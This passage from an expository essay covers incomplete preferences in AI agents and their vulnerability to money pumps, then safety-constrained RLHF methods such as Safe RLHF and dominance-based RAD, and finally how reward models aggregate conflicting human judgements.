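*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015) that removes every option that is worse than another, then any option exactly as good as a removed one. Petersen applies Bradley's rule to plans. At each point, the agent looks at the plans that are still acceptable and picks one that none of the others dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that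 follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and reasons backwards from the end of the problem never ends up with a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. Agents that choose the best-looking plan at each step also avoid dominated plans, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

The machine has to either remember the options it has turned down or commit to a plan and keep to it. Otherwise, a machine holding $B$ has no reason to refuse $A$. A machine that gave up $A^+$ must refuse $A$, but one that started with $B$ may accept the same offer. Gustafsson defends the principle that only the options still ahead can affect what it is rational to choose, which forbids this difference. But someone with gaps in their preferences can reasonably treat a rejected option as relevant, and a log of past decisions is easy to build into a machine.

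Giving the machine foresight is harder. Suppose the machine accepts $B$, and $B$ then unexpectedly becomes impossible, leaving only $A$ and something worse than $A$. Thornley's rule now forbids both. The machine should take $A$, so the rule needs an exception for surprises. Thornley would attribute the loss to the machine's ignorance rather than to its preferences, since an agent with a complete ranking can also lose out when something unexpected happens.

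### Whether capable agents will fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its ranking of outcomes has an incentive to remove them. They imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. David values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at 1, 2 and 3, and John values them at 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

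Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If each gives up his veto beforehand, both gain:

| | Possible toppings | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vetoes | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Give up the vetoes | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Their chance of anchovy stays at one half, but they now get pepperoni where they would have got mushroom. If the second offer were twice as likely as the first, David could give up his veto with probability one half, which would again leave the chance of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents have further contracts of this kind to make unless their preferences are complete or have only harmless gaps that a utility function can treat as ties. They don't present a fully rigorous proof, and they list several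 weak points. For example, the two people look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree on how likely each offer is.

The example is a strong case against vetoing one trade at a time, but an agent that compares whole policies does not need the contract, because giving up both vetoes is a policy that dominates keeping them. The remaining dispute is whether choosing such a policy amounts to having a complete ranking. If the agent can randomise, any policy that survives mixture dominance is best for some weighting of its utility functions, as the section on committees explained. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour under that policy could describe the agent as maximising a single weighted sum.

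Petersen replies that the observer would confuse what the agent chose with what it was permitted to choose. A mule that can't rank hay and water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that there are some options between which the agent never settles, however many choices it faces and even when options turn up that it had never conceived of. A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the rule only moves all the settling to the first moment.

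Both descriptions fit the behaviour under one policy, but the agents they describe respond differently to changes. Slightly improving the policy that the agent did not pick would break a tie but might not close a gap in the ranking, as with Patricia's extra $1,000. The commenter's worry remains serious for a machine with owners. If the machine commits at the start to one plan for its whole working life, its owners gain little from the fact that it could have picked another.

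### What to do inside the permissible set

A machine with several permissible policies still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists possibilities including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, and searching further for a clearly better option. If the machine has probabilities over rankings, it could take the option most likely to be best when that option's probability exceeds the next one's by some margin, and otherwise ask a person.

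In the assistance game above, the uncertain machine gains 3 by deferring to the fallible person, so it should ask if the loss from asking is less than 3. Benavoli and colleagues show that if there is any such loss, a machine that is certain never asks, even if the person never errs. Asking is also impractical for a self-driving car, which can't hand every hard choice to its driver. When a policy affects several stakeholders, it matters whom the machine asks. If it asks the farms to choose between $A^+$ and $B$, they will choose $A^+$, which amounts to giving them all the weight. The council is a better choice because it answers to both groups.

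If the machine randomises, it should randomise between whole policies. If it tosses a coin at each offer in the flood example, it has a 1/4 chance of ending up with $A$. A single toss between $A^+$ and $B$ never leads to $A$ and gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 5. Wang thinks picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often seems wrong when the stakes are high, and notes that randomising may make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

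A machine that keeps the default unless another option dominates it avoids the money pump, because it never gives up $A^+$. But suppose it starts with $A$ and can reach $A^+$ only by switching to $B$ first. If it checks one offer at a time, it refuses $B$ and leaves both stakeholders worse off than they would be with $A^+$. It should therefore compare the default with complete plans, including plans that pass through unranked options.

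People sometimes settle a hard choice by thinking until their priorities change. Wang doubts that present AI agents can do this, because people design the procedures that change the agents' objectives, and also gives reasons for not wanting them to. An agent that can revise its priorities might do so in ways its users would reject, and there may be some trade-offs between people that only people should make. When there is no time to ask the stakeholders, they could have agreed beforehand on a default or a lottery, so that the agent doesn't set the weights for them.

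## Training a language model under a dominance constraint

A language model is a policy because it gives a probability distribution over responses to every prompt. Training normally produces one model, whereas the treatment example in an earlier section produced a list of undominated plans. But a designer can use dominance during training by requiring the new model's responses to be less harmful than an earlier model's at every point in the range from mildest to worst.

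### Reward, cost and average harm

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is more helpful and which is more harmful. They also label each response safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. A reward model then learns to give each response a number $R$, and estimates the probability that annotators find response $y$ more helpful than $y'$ as

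$$\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. A cost model learns to score harm, $C$, in the same way. The safety labels set the zero point of this score, so a positive cost means a harmful response.

In the last stage, the language model writes responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That constraint is hard to enforce for every possible response, so they limited only the average cost. They maximised $E[R]-\lambda E[C]$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost was above the limit and lowering it when the cost was below. This is a scalar objective in which $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm.

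A model can meet a limit on its average cost and still give harmful responses. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues imagine a model whose responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is harmful. They call this safety compensation. In one of their experiments, a model that already met the limit gave unsafe responses nearly half the time, and further training under the same limit didn't make it safer. They therefore penalise only the positive part of each response's cost, so that very safe responses can't offset harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different problem, that a model may meet the limit on the training data by luck.

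### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes another alternative, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which members of the same group published in March 2026. RAD compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training.

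Let $Q_{new}(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the new model's responses do not exceed, and let $Q_{ref}(q)$ be the same for the reference. Low costs are good, so the new model dominates if $Q_{new}(q) \le Q_{ref}(q)$ for every $q$, with a strict inequality over some range. RAD measures the total improvement,

$$G=\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{ref}(q)-Q_{new}(q),\,0\big)\,dq,$$

and requires $G$ to be at least some chosen amount $\kappa$.

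To use $G$ in training, RAD restates it as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. It pairs equal numbers of responses from the two models and scores each pair by how far the new model's cost falls below the other's, or zero if it doesn't. $G$ is the lowest average score that any pairing can give, and pairing the responses in order of cost achieves it. The best pairing can change abruptly when costs change slightly, which makes it hard to work out how to adjust the model. RAD therefore allows each response to be split among several partners and slightly favours spread-out pairings, which makes the measure smooth.

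### The link to risk measures

A designer may care more about the worst responses than about typical ones. A spectral risk measure expresses this by averaging the quantiles with weights $w(q)$ that add up to 1 and do not fall as $q$ rises:

$$\rho_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq.$$

Weighting all quantiles equally gives the average cost. Putting all the weight on the top tenth gives the average cost of the worst tenth of responses, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. If the new model dominates the reference, each of its cost quantiles is no higher than the reference's, so none of these measures can be higher either.

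RAD can put the same weights into its improvement measure. Write $G_w$ for the weighted improvement and $B_w$ for the weighted deterioration, which adds up the quantiles at which the new model is worse. Then

$$\rho_w(\text{ref})-\rho_w(\text{new}) = G_w-B_w.$$

Requiring $G_w \ge \kappa$ therefore lowers the risk measure by at least $\kappa$ if $B_w$ is zero.

### What the experiments found

RAD's designers made their reference model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on the *BeaverTails* (2023) dataset, which rates responses separately for helpfulness and harm. They set $\kappa$ to 10 and compared RAD with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, using a limit of −10 on the average cost. The two requirements are comparable because the reference model's average cost was about zero.

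On the dataset's test prompts, the cost model rated 55 per cent of the reference's responses and 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's as safe. RAD's designers also used HarmBench, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, which they had not used in training. There another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful. The figures are averages over three training runs:

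| RAD's weights | Safe responses | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Proportional to $q$ | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Proportional to $q^2$ | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Proportional to $e^{3q}$ | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang's formula from insurance | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

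The plain dominance constraint, which weights all responses equally, did no better than a limit on the average. The gains came from giving more weight to the worst responses, but they were modest, and some of the HarmBench percentages varied by more than 10 points between runs. Some of the safer versions were also less helpful. The version that used only the worst tenth of responses won fewer comparisons on reward than Safe RLHF, although the last three in the table were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

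The constraint may not be the only reason for the differences, because RAD and Safe RLHF used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. GPT-4o-mini is also an imperfect judge. In later work by Chittepu and colleagues, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from dedicated reward and cost models, so it may partly have been judging overall quality.

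### Whether the constraint delivers dominance

RAD's constraint sets a minimum for the improvements but no maximum for the deteriorations. Suppose every response from the reference costs 1, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 99 per cent of cases and 100 in the rest. The improvement is

$$G = 0.99 \times (1-0) = 0.99,$$

so the new model passes if $\kappa$ is 0.9. But it does not dominate, because its worst responses are a hundred times as costly as anything the reference produces. The deterioration is $0.01 \times 99 = 0.99$, which cancels the improvement exactly and leaves the average cost at 1. The new model even fails the test of almost dominance from the section on climate policy, since half the area between the two distributions counts against it.

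If the rare responses cost 1,000 instead of 100, the average cost rises to 10, but $G$ is still 0.99. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint while exceeding a limit on the average cost. Halving the frequency of these responses raises $G$ to 0.995, but making them less severe doesn't change $G$ unless their cost falls below 1.

Weighting the tail doesn't remove the mismatch between measured improvement and average cost. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the measured improvement is 0.9 because the new model is better on nine tenths of that range, but the average cost of the worst tenth rises from 1 to 10.

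RAD's guarantee is conditional on the deterioration vanishing. The RAD paper says that the deterioration typically approaches zero as training finishes, but its results don't settle whether it did, because they include only the difference between improvement and deterioration. That difference would be positive under dominance, but also if a large improvement outweighed a smaller deterioration. The version based only on the worst tenth had a lower tail risk than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so neither model dominated the other.

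The obvious repair is to limit the deterioration directly:

$$B=\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{new}(q)-Q_{ref}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero with a positive $G$ requires true dominance. This may be too strict, since a single response costlier than the reference's worst would violate it, and no finite sample can show that such responses never occur. A small positive $\varepsilon$ is more practical, but the designer then has to justify its value, as with the limits on extreme preferences in the climate case. Alternatively, *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that lets users require improvements at particular quantiles. Requiring an improvement at the 99.5th percentile would exclude the model in the example, but requiring one at the 90th would not.

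A limit on the average cost is at least simple to apply. Chittepu and colleagues returned to such a limit in July 2026 for a method that leaves the language model unchanged, generates several responses and picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. In the theory behind the method, the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so they can find the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

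### Whose costs the constraint compares

RAD combines the responses to all prompts before it computes the quantiles. Suppose two equally large groups use a model, and each asks its own kind of question:

| | Cost to group 1 | Cost to group 2 | Combined costs, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 4 | 1, 4 |
| New model | 3 | 1 | 1, 3 |

The new model dominates because it is equally good in the lower half of the combined distribution and better in the upper half, but group 1's cost has tripled. Pooled dominance therefore does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, so even a training method that enforced it perfectly could make one group worse off.

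One argument for the pooled test is that someone with an equal chance of belonging to either group would prefer the new model, whatever their attitude to risk. But the members of group 1 know which group they are in, and may reasonably ask why they should bear a higher cost.

Requiring dominance within each group is stricter than requiring it only for the combined distribution. The combined distribution function is the average of the groups' functions, weighted by group size. If group sizes stay the same and every group's distribution improves, the combined distribution must improve too, but it can also improve when some group's does not.

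Separating the costs by group is not enough if the groups also disagree about what is harmful, because a cost model trained on everyone's judgements gives each response a single number, as does the reward model.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain how a reward model combines conflicting judgements. If there are unlimited comparisons and the model can give each response any score, the reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

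At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward raises the predicted win rate against every alternative, so the responses that actually win more often must have higher rewards.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
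|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although most annotators prefer A. This may be a sensible compromise, as B is nobody's last choice. But if the designer leaves out C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A comes first. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace each split judgement with the majority's view before training. This looks like data cleaning, but it can decide which group's preference prevails, because the model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Here, that again puts A first.

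Real reward models can't score each response independently, and this can make them violate even the Pareto principle. Suppose a reward model can score responses only by length, and every annotator ranks a ten-line response first, a two-line response second and a three-line response last. The best fit rewards length, because annotators prefer the ten-line response to both shorter ones. The model therefore scores the three-line response above the two-line one, although every annotator prefers the reverse. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that similar failures can occur with many features and for a wide range of training objectives.

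The reward is not a sum of utilities in Harsanyi's sense either. A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly. One response might be worth 2 to everyone, and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first. A single comparison from each annotator can't reveal this difference, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same results as one that is evenly divided over them. Two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to detect it, under fairly mild conditions.

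### Keeping stakeholders separate

Nash learning trains the language model to produce responses that are preferred as often as possible to those of the strongest competing model, without using a single reward. If majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes several responses instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. However, the method still pools the annotators' preferences. In the example above, the model always chooses A, which beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so the minority gets its last choice.

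Halpern and colleagues also describe methods that preserve the disagreement. A developer can train a reward model for each group, fit a set of reward models that together reproduce the observed split, or estimate a separate reward for each user. The system can then offer several responses, pick the one that suits the user, or choose a reward model at random. Giving each person their own response works well for private questions, but doesn't help when all the stakeholders have to share one response.

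*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies person-by-person dominance to language model training. Several people rank a sample of the model's outputs. The method moves probability from one output to another only if everyone ranks the second higher, so each person's new prospect equals or dominates their old one.

They tested the method on a simulated robot, not a language model. Two rankers both liked short routes, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain areas. The table gives the change in average reward, in standard deviations of the original policy's reward:

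| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Equal mixture of their rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play on comparisons | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| Dominance for each ranker | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only the dominance method helped both rankers, but self-play produced a larger combined gain. A designer who maximises the equal mixture would choose self-play, even though it leaves ranker 2 worse off.

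Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of people grows (see the section on committees), so someone would oppose almost any change to a model that serves millions of people.

A designer could instead apply RAD's comparison to each of a few large groups, with a separate cost model and limit on deterioration for each. The tails would be hard to measure. In a batch of 1,000 responses, a group that sends 5 per cent of the prompts receives about 50, so the worst 1 per cent of its responses is only half a response.
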